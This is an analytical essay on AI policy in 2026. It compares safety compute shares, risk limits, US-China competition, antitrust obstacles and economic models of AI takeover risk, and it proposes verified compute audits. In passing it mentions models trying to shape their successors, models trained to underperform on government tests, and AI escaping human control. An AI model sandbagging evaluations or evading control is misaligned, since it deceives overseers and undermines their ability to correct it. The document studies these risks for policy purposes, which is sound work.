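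Its example is a limit of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. If they all ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42 percent.

That is close to the 40 percent the group gives as an achievable target, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The group calls the limit "enormously high". A monthly limit is also not enough, because if slower development stretched the dangerous period to 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would rise to 60 percent.

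Under a risk limit, a company could lower its assessed risk, and so be allowed to continue, by withdrawing a model it catches trying to shape its successor, choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or spending more on monitoring. It would get no extra compute for these precautions under a 15 percent cap.

But risk estimates are easier to manipulate than compute shares. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and nobody could prove that a particular estimate was biased. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A company might still bribe officials to overlook a breach of a compute share, but the breach would be easier to prove. Risk limits would also do little for alignment research that pays off only after several years, since they reward companies for keeping near-term risk low.

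A possible compromise is to keep compute shares but adjust them as capabilities change. The AI Futures Project would base the adjustments on government tests of companies' unreleased models, though companies might train models to underperform on them. An earlier proposal, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, combines a hard cap on compute for internal research with a progressive tax on use below the cap. The tax makes each additional unit of research more expensive but lets the company decide which projects are worth the price.

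In November, the policy analyst Leicht (2026) warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people were backing pacing without agreeing on what it meant, and that many of the proposed mechanisms were flawed. He expects governments to try pacing anyway, perhaps in a hurry. A compute share is the better first attempt despite its poor timing, because an auditor can at least measure it.

### When the limit ends

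A cap also leaves a company with chips that it can quickly move back to capability research. If a cap of 15 percent of compute ends and the company returns to 66 percent, its capability research gets 4.4 times as much compute overnight. The AI Futures Project calls such capacity "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast surge. It considers the danger greater under an international agreement, which might last many years, than under a shorter American one.

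The surge could also begin while the limit is in force if one company or country cheats. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a proposal to deter this by threatening to destroy the cheater's computing power. If detection takes several days, the intelligence explosion may already be over. The cheater might also have time to copy its model and research elsewhere before losing its data centres.

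Research advances can accumulate, just as chips can. Lifland warns that if companies delay only their large training runs, their researchers will keep finding better methods. Rivals may steal these methods before the next large run, which will use all of them at once. He calls this buildup a "software overhang" and wants companies to slow the research itself.

Anthropic's own delay carries some of this risk. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would start training its next flagship model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged they would make up for part of the delay. Moving staff to safety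 work slows capability research, which delaying the training run alone would not do.

A government could reduce the surge by lifting a cap gradually. To go from 15 to 66 percent over a year, it would raise the cap each month by about 13 percent of its current level. Because the company's total compute would also be growing, its capability research would still have about 18 times as much compute at the end of the year as at the start. The government would need to monitor the total as well as the share.

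## September–December 2026: Rival companies, China and competition law

Anthropic's delay did not oblige its rivals to delay too. Amodei called even six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Any company that moves compute to safety takes a similar risk of falling behind if its rivals do not do the same.

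### Why nobody wants to go first

Rodriguez (2026) argues in a podcast episode on slowing AI that while one company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. In a hypothetical example, companies A and B both face this risk as each decides whether to move a fifth of its compute from capability research to safety.

Each company earns $10 billion a year. Moving its compute slows a company's product development, which costs it $1 billion. If only one company moves its compute, it also loses $3 billion in profit to its rival. A serious accident would hurt the whole industry, so each company also faces an expected loss of $6 billion. Each company that moves its compute reduces that expected loss by $2 billion for both.

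| Yearly result, in billions of dollars | B moves compute | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A moves compute | A: 7, B: 7 | A: 2, B: 9 |
| A does not | A: 9, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 4 |

Whatever B does, A is $2 billion better off leaving its compute where it is, and the same is true for B. So they end up with $4 billion each, although each would have $7 billion if both moved their compute, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

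Let c be the cost of moving compute, m the profit that goes to the rival, and r the reduction in each company's expected loss. Moving alone pays only if r > c + m, while moving together pays if 2r > c. A common rule removes m, because neither company gains on the other. Each could still profit by cheating, so the penalty for cheating must exceed c + m − r, which is $2 billion here. If auditors caught only half the cheating, it would have to exceed $4 billion. The table leaves out harm to everyone outside the two companies, so a government might reasonably require more than the companies would choose together.

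According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that laboratories have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. If he is right, r in the example is large enough for a company to act alone. His argument may hold for faults that customers notice, but it is less convincing for a model that behaves well in tests and badly later.

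Investors may also be more patient than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, WPXI reports. Other news may have moved the price, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

A company that goes first will probably lose more as AI does more of the research. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. Rodriguez points out that if a rival's AI could do all the research, the rival might make several months' progress in that month. If m rose from $3 billion to $6 billion in the example, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion.

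Companies might escape the dilemma without a government, because they compete with the same rivals year after year. The AI Futures Project suggests that if they all trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down step by step, each continuing only as long as the others did. But one defector could restart the race. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

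### How far behind China is

A federal rule could bind every American company but not Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. If the Chinese companies kept developing AI at full speed, American restraint might give China the lead.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements, and the group shows no calculation for them. Together they imply that Chinese developers would advance at roughly half the present American pace if they had no new American work to copy.

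In December 2026 ChinaTalk explained its estimates in more detail. It puts the gap between Chinese models and the American frontier at 6 to 7 months, starting from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Epoch AI uses public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that the true lead is about two months longer, but does not include this in its main figure.

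ChinaTalk uses work by IFP to estimate how large the gap between American and Chinese laboratories would be without distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest gives them a 13-month lead. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. Adding those 6.5 months to the observed gap gives an estimate of 13 to 14 months.

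The two methods agree well, since 13 minus 6.5 is close to the seven months that Epoch AI observed, but this is weak confirmation. The gap would also be seven months if compute were worth 20 months and copying 13. IFP also had little evidence on distillation, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

### Why a slower leader may slow its followers

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, they can adopt methods that American laboratories have proved, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Some may steal research or model weights. All of these become less useful if American laboratories slow down.

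How long the lead lasts depends on both countries' speeds. Let G be the lead, measured in months of progress at the present American pace, and let u and c be the later American and Chinese speeds as fractions of that pace. If c is greater than u, China catches up after

G/(c − u) months.

The table assumes a six-month lead.

| Chinese pace after the slowdown | United States halts | United States at a quarter of its pace | United States at half its pace |
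|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the present American pace | 12 months | 24 months | Never |
| Three quarters | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Equal to it | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |

The upper left figure matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of one year. If the United States slowed down without stopping, Chinese companies would still have something to copy, so their pace would probably stay above half.

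American companies could delay releasing new models without slowing American research. If they held each model back for six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between the two countries to stay about the same or widen. But the delay would not move any compute to safety.

Racing may also fail to preserve the lead because of theft. The AI Futures Project writes that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a very powerful model soon after a company builds it. Slowing down while improving security could therefore give the United States a larger lead when it matters most.

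Chinese companies are also short of chips. In July, Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years.

### The case that the lead would be lost

IFP's figures also provide the best argument against a strict cap. If 16 times as much compute gives a 13-month lead, each halving of the ratio shortens the lead by 13/4, or 3.25, months. The November proposal would cut American companies' capability research from 66 to 15 percent of their compute. If Chinese companies kept their present allocation, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 16 times to 3.6 times, and the resulting lead from 13 months to about six. Copying would eliminate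 that lead if it still gained China 6.5 months.

The August floors would leave 5 percent for capability research. The ratio would then fall to 1.2, which is worth less than a month even without any copying.

These gaps would take time to emerge, and copying would probably help less as the lead shrank. If copying still erased half of the lead, the November cap would leave about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. I think that is plausible for a moderate cap but too optimistic for the August floors.

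Chinese progress may also depend less on American work than the estimates assume. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the reduction lasts, Chinese developers are already learning to manage without American models and would lose less from an American slowdown. It may not last, because they can buy resold access to Claude and still see each action it takes when it writes software.

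The compute ratio could shrink too. Transformer reports that Moonshot almost certainly trained its strong Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand, according to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. If AI soon automates research, a Chinese company that gets ahead even briefly might stay ahead.

The main reply is that a cap leaves the chips in place. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This would require American officials to know what Chinese companies had built but not released, and to act on it within weeks. Stricter chip controls would also help. By IFP's figures, halving the compute available to Chinese laboratories would restore about three months of the lead.

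### Why companies cannot simply agree

American companies could escape their dilemma by agreeing on a compute share, but this might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and bare restrictions on output. They judge others under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

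A joint cap on capability research could count as a restriction on output, because the companies would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Holland & Knight expects a court to treat companies more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research but set their own development timelines. A shared promise to spend at least 5 percent of compute on safety is therefore easier to defend than a shared 15 percent cap on capability research.

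Companies that limit competition for the sake of safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project.

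The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and it limits damages if the companies notify the government. Competitors could use it to pool chips for a safety study, but it is much less likely to cover a promise that each company will do less of its own research.

The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion, according to Clubic, after they worked together on reducing emissions and agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that all agreed to spend exactly 5 percent on safety might face a similar charge. A minimum would leave them free to compete by spending more.

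On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver. Two days after that, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

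The plaintiffs in the AI class action may struggle to prove that the alleged agreement harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers accused Google of holding back innovation in search. The judge dismissed it because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI case was still going in November, when a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from it (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

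### Commitment, exemption or mandate

A company can decide on its own to move compute to safety without breaking the Sherman Act, which covers agreements. Anthropic's training delay was such a decision. But a company that commits alone risks falling behind its rivals, and if it publicly invites them to follow, a plaintiff may argue that their replies formed an agreement.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that lets companies agree on a share of computing power for safety and defensive research. This would remove the legal risk but not the incentive to cheat, so the agreement would still need audits and penalties. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that established companies would use an exemption to keep out competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And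 Antitrust*.

Enforcers are more open to official guidance, such as their 2014 statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey also preferred guidance to an exemption. But guidance governs only what the agencies do, so private plaintiffs can still sue, though Mondaq notes that a court may find the guidance persuasive.

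A government mandate avoids most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another. It can also include the penalty that makes cheating unprofitable. Even the consumers suing the four companies do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The obstacle is finding a government willing to impose such a mandate.

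### Positions on binding rules

President Trump has rejected calls for binding limits. In September he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China.

His administration instead relies on a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones the White House announced do not include a compute share.

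The next Congress may be more willing to regulate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would still need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Frontier Act, an existing bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would be binding, but the bill would not require companies to devote more compute to safety.

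Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Within hours of his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). As reported, both proposals would limit what companies build but let them decide how to divide their compute. Zuckerberg has not endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Elon Musk backed Amodei's call in September, but his company SpaceXAI had already challenged a California AI law in court.

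## October–November 2026: Who should give up the compute

The August and November proposals would take compute away from capability research and give most of it to customers. A government could instead ask customers to give up some of theirs. Gan's November 2026 preprint uses a mathematical model to compare these two sources of extra compute for safety research. The model covers one regulated company, and the chances of catastrophe used in it are assumptions, mainly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The results show only what would follow if the assumptions were true.

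### The company and its limits

The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the company devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research (x), 5 percent to safety research (s) and 45 percent to customers (i). Total compute (K) doubles every six months.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the pace

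dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

The term φ(F) is the productivity of AI research when the company's best model has capability F. It rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. The exponent ε describes how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it to 1/2, so a company needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. With K doubling every six months, research capacity, (xK)^ε, doubles every 12 months.

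A regulator chooses the shares that make a catastrophe least likely, without cutting customers' service by more than a certain amount or delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit accounts for the risk that a rival might overtake the company, and comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate for China.

### How long a smaller research share delays AI

Suppose the company lowers its research share from 50 percent to x and keeps it there. At any given date and capability, its pace falls to m = √(x/0.5) of what it would have been. By month 18 at full speed, the company has accumulated research capacity proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83. The slower company needs the same total but accumulates it at m times the rate, so it finishes in month t, where

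m × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83, so t = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/m).

The productivity term drops out because the company passes through the same capabilities at either speed. If the research share falls from 50 to 45 percent, m is √0.9, or about 0.95, and the company finishes in month 18.6. The table applies the formula to larger cuts.

| Research share | Pace relative to full speed (m) | Delay | Delay if compute did not grow |
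|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 95 percent | 0.6 months | 1.0 months |
| 40 percent | 89 percent | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 25 percent | 71 percent | 4.1 months | 7.5 months |
| 15 percent | 55 percent | 7.4 months | 14.9 months |
| 5 percent | 32 percent | 15.1 months | 38.9 months |

Halving the research compute adds about four months, rather than the 18 months it would add if the work took twice as long. Pace rises with the square root of compute, so half the compute still gives 71 percent of the pace, which by itself would add 7.5 months. The delay is shorter than that because compute keeps growing, so the company does the postponed work with more chips. With the same growth, halving the share would add 5.4 months if pace rose in direct proportion to compute (ε = 1).

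The simpler calculation for the November cap gave a six-month delay for each halving at the same growth rate. In Gan's model, the delay starts at zero and builds up as the work proceeds, and it would approach six months only if the takeoff period were very long.

Without spillover, any constant research share below about 8 percent breaks the 12-month limit, including the 5 percent that the August floors allow.

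### Danger and safety knowledge

A catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, if it has not happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the monthly risk of using AI of capability F, since each month brings new opportunities for it to escape control. The second, k, is the risk of each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is itself risky. A slower company spends more months at each level, which raises the total risk from h but doesn't change the total from k. Slowing down therefore helps only if people learn enough in the extra time to offset the added risk.

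What they learn is S, the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves all later danger. Each month adds

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)].

Half of the learning at the normal 5 percent share needs no reserved compute, for example because staff learn from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so quadrupling the safety share to 20 percent speeds up learning by only 50 percent. After 18 months at the normal share, safety knowledge (S) is 1.55, and the danger is 21 percent of what it would be without safety knowledge. With a safety share of 14.8 percent, S reaches 2.11 and the danger falls to 12 percent of that baseline.

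Adding up λ over the whole period gives the total danger H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 percent at full speed. He chooses the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40 percent, which is his reading of another AI Futures Project estimate. This choice makes safety research quite productive.

### Customers or capability research

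The value of customer service in the model is the square root of customers' compute multiplied by the quality of the models. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. If capability research keeps its 50 percent, customers must keep a share i for which

√(i/0.45) = 1 − 0.115, so i = 0.352.

The remaining 14.8 percent goes to safety. Customers lose over a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value, because they give up the least valuable uses first. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent, and no new model arrives late.

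Starting from this allocation, Gan asks where the next small amount of safety compute should come from. Taking it from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more, because the delay gives safety knowledge time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when the company no longer needs chips for capability research and can let customers use them.

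The harm from that second wait depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share will jump to 95 percent at the end of the takeoff period. Taking compute from capability research then harms customers 68 percent more than taking it from them directly, and the 25 percent larger benefit doesn't make up for that. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the company designed those data centres for training, their share stays at 45 percent and taking compute from research harms them 6 percent less. The two sources are equally good when customers would have 63.5 percent of the compute after the takeoff period. Customers are the better source above that share, but capability research should also contribute below it.

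This comparison assumes the company has no further use for capability research once its AI surpasses the best experts. A real company would probably continue that research. If it kept a third of its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety, customers would get about 62 percent, just below the threshold.

### The advantage of early spending

The regulator can do better by changing the safety share over time. In the best schedule that Gan found using only customers' compute, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops to 5 percent once capability is halfway to its endpoint. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 58 percent with a constant share to 51 percent. A single switch from 25.8 percent to 5 percent, made when capability is 30 percent of the way to its endpoint, does almost as well, with a probability of 52 percent.

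Knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger, and in this scenario three quarters of the danger arises in the second half of capability development. Giving compute to safety research early also takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then.

Early spending also benefits from a more doubtful assumption, that what the company learns depends on safety's share of compute regardless of the total. Compute grows eightfold during the 18 months, but under this assumption researchers learn no more each month from 5 percent of it at the end than at the start. If learning rose with the square root of total compute, early spending would have a smaller advantage, though Gan's formula for that case still favours it.

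The table gives the probability of catastrophe for larger sacrifices by customers. Only the first column of results uses a constant share. The last two allow cuts to capability research as well.

| Service customers can lose | Customers' compute, constant share | Customers' compute, best schedule | Both sources, if customers can use all freed compute | Both sources, if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
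| 11.5 percent | 58 percent | 51 percent | 51 percent | 50 percent |
| 34.5 percent | 41 percent | 36 percent | 34 percent | 28 percent |
| 69.1 percent | 31 percent | 30 percent | 21 percent | 15 percent |

When the sacrifice is smallest, the source of the compute matters much less than the timing. When the sacrifice is larger, customers have so little compute left that taking more from them causes a very large loss. Once the regulator allows customers to lose about 30 percent of their service, taking any further compute from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers, even if they could use all the compute that cutting the research frees.

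The starting probability of 75 percent is near the top of the range of published estimates. Gan also uses 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The best schedule with customers' compute reduces 25 percent to 14, and 10 percent to about 5. The model's main result is that this schedule cuts the total danger, H, by nearly half in each case. That result depends on how productive safety research is. If a 12-month pause reduced the probability from 75 to only 50 percent, the best schedule would leave it at 58 percent instead of 51.

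### How easily the answer changes

With the small service loss of 11.5 percent, whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on several numbers that nobody knows well, including the research share before the rule takes effect. If that share is above 64 percent, capability research should give up the compute, because each percentage point taken from a large share causes less delay. If it is below 42 percent, customers should. Both results hold however much freed compute customers can use.

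Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes about 7 percentage points for free users and perhaps 4 for safety. Without them the figure is about 62 percent, slightly below the threshold for his conclusion. OpenAI's research share in 2025 was about half, so its answer would depend on how much of the freed compute its customers could use.

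Gan also notes that Anthropic keeps most of its compute for research even though it has more demand than it can serve, so it apparently values another chip in research more than the revenue the chip would earn. He thinks a regulator who also counts the risk of catastrophe would cut that research before rationing customers further. But part of the research's value to Anthropic is staying ahead of rivals, which the model leaves out.

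How customers value extra compute matters even more. The square root implies that if the price of AI fell by 10 percent, customers would use about 20 percent more. The estimates Gan cites suggest an increase only slightly above 10 percent, which means that the value of extra use declines much faster than he assumes. Taking a large amount of compute from customers would then sacrifice a lot of value. With a fourth root instead of a square root, the 63.5 percent threshold rises to 240 percent, so taking compute from capability research always sacrifices less value. However, the estimates measure short-run behaviour, and customers may respond more strongly over several years.

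It would be better to take the compute from customers than from capability research if safety research were unproductive. If researchers learned at less than about a sixth of the assumed rate, the extra months at a slower company would add more danger than the extra knowledge prevented. Even so, the evidence on prices and on Anthropic's spending makes the case for cutting capability research stronger than the main scenario suggests.

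### When safety research also advances capability

A law would have to set the shares before anyone knew how well safety research works, so Gan looks for a constant allocation that performs reasonably well under 13 assumptions about safety research. In some, safety research is less productive or its results partly stop applying to stronger models. In three, a unit of compute spent on safety also advances capability, by a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. The AI Futures Project assumed the same ratio for its 25 percent floor.

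Suppose customers can use all the freed compute and can lose up to 11.5 percent of their service. The chosen allocation gives safety 14.5 percent and leaves capability research at 50 percent. In the ten cases without spillover, no other constant allocation that Gan tested within the limits does better. With spillover, the probability of catastrophe can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known about the spillover.

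Little of that gap comes from faster capability progress. With a 14.5 percent safety share, spillover makes capability research about 2 percent faster, because

√[(50 + 0.2 × 14.5) / (50 + 0.2 × 5)] ≈ 1.02.

This raises the probability of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. The rest is a missed opportunity to move more compute to safety. Spillover gives customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they lose, so an informed regulator could move more without exceeding the limit on lost service. A regulator who wrongly assumed spillover would take too much compute from customers.

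Learning whether there was spillover would remove the whole 5.9-point gap. Since learning only whether safety research was productive would not reduce it, auditors have a good reason to measure spillover early.

Even the best available allocation can fail to prevent most catastrophes. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and the danger is otherwise unchanged, the chosen allocation reduces the probability of catastrophe from 98 to 97 percent. If the full danger of highly capable AI persists after the takeoff period and declines only as knowledge grows, the probability stays at 99 percent.

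### Growth and survival

Most economic models of the subject compare safety with the wealth of a whole society rather than with the service one company provides. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but might cause human extinction. They should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, that value is about six. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the ratio is 10/1 = 10, so people should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

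How long this takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would reach one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the ratio is five, already below six, so they should stop at once. Jones makes a large exception if AI also helps people live much longer. They might then reasonably accept a higher risk, because both sides of the comparison are measured in lives.

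In that model, people can reduce the danger only by stopping. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, lets them pay for safety instead. If s is the share of income they should spend on it, then

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

A cautious version of the calculation assumes that 1 percent more spending reduces the risk by 0.01 percent, that the risk is 1 percent, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. The main calculation gives 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, and most of the cases Jones considers justify at least 1 percent, even if future generations are given no value.

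One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, nearly 200 times Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute in late 2026. Safety research could not absorb that much money soon because so few people can direct the work. The 15.8 percent figure also depends on a guess that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about speed. They point out that halting technological progress is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. Suppose a society faces a 1 percent yearly risk until it develops a solution. If that takes 20 years, the total risk is 18 percent, but if faster progress cuts that to ten years, the total risk is just under 10 percent. Growth also makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety. The rate of technological progress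 with the lowest total risk is therefore usually above zero, and may be high.

*Existential Risk and Growth* and Gan's paper are less opposed than they seem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology as a whole, so faster progress brings both protective and dangerous inventions sooner. Gan considers moving compute from one kind of work to another, which is closer to Bostrom's idea of developing protection first. Both models also include the danger of spending longer at each level of technology.

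The growth models and Gan's model differ more on when to spend on safety. In the growth models, people spend a larger share on safety as they get richer, because another dollar of consumption means less to them. In Gan's model, the ratio of safety compute to customers' compute falls by at least 10 percent a month while neither is at a limit. His regulator values a unit of service equally on any date, and the danger ends within 18 months at full speed, so safety research loses value as the end approaches. If the danger lasted for decades, the advice to spend early and then cut back would be much weaker.

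### More than one company

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes the rivals that Gan leaves out. In its model, several firms race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety once, at the start, so the model can't show whether safety spending should come early or late. Spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share that goes to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely.

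When there are enough firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects building such AI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe caused by a rival would harm it anyway, so it might as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. It also makes a catastrophe more likely when many firms are racing, but less likely when there are only a few, since each can then put more into safety as well as speed. In an industry with only a handful of leading developers, a tax or limit on compute could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, unless it also controlled how firms divided their remaining compute between safety and speed. Requiring firms to devote a set share of their compute to safety avoids this problem by fixing that division directly.

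UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, says the paper also found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. This can leave all of them better off. Unlike in the earlier example of companies A and B, a rival here responds to the commitment, so a company that goes first may gain. A government could also enter the race with its own project that put safety before speed, which could lead private firms to be more cautious.

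## November 2026: How a declared share could be checked

A floor or a cap works only if someone outside the company can tell how the company used its chips. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent for safety, for example, depends on Anthropic's own classification. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company regularly reports how it used its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland made the case for it, and Dean and Larsen published a method a week later.

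Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such records, including plans that set no compute share. For example, a rule that allowed only nine-month-old models to do AI research would fail if a newer model could do the research on unmonitored chips. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the recorded compute went where the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland considers publication useful but less necessary than the audit.

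### One job from the log to the report

Suppose a company has the equivalent of 1 million H100s and divides them as Dean and Larsen's example does before any reallocation. A researcher on its safety team wants to know whether a deception detector that works on a small model also works on a larger one. She trains the larger model to lie about certain topics and runs the detector on its answers. The job occupies 512 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for 72 hours.

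The company first logs each job, recording the type of chip, the chip-hours and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, amount of text, and whether the output feeds into training |
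| Internal use of models | User's account, model, amount of text, whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs it started |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, and the work it monitors |

The researcher's job belongs in the first row. AI agents now start much of the work, so an auditor may need to follow the links between jobs to trace a long chain back to a person.

The company then converts the job's 36,864 chip-hours (512 × 72) to a common unit. A Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, so the job used roughly 24,600 H100-equivalent hours, or 0.007 percent of the 336 million the whole company has in two weeks. Outsiders could not do this conversion for a real company such as Anthropic. Its prospectus names chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but Tom's Hardware reports that it does not give the proportions. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish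 the conversion ratios they use.

Next, AI systems and human reviewers classify the work. They label the detector test non-capability research because it does not make any model more capable.

The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips kept ready for breakdowns, machines that are out of service, and new racks not yet in use. In the example, 7 percent of the compute is idle, or 23.5 million hours. An auditor who has a separate count of the company's chips can check whether the accounts add up:

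unexplained compute = total − logged work − idle.

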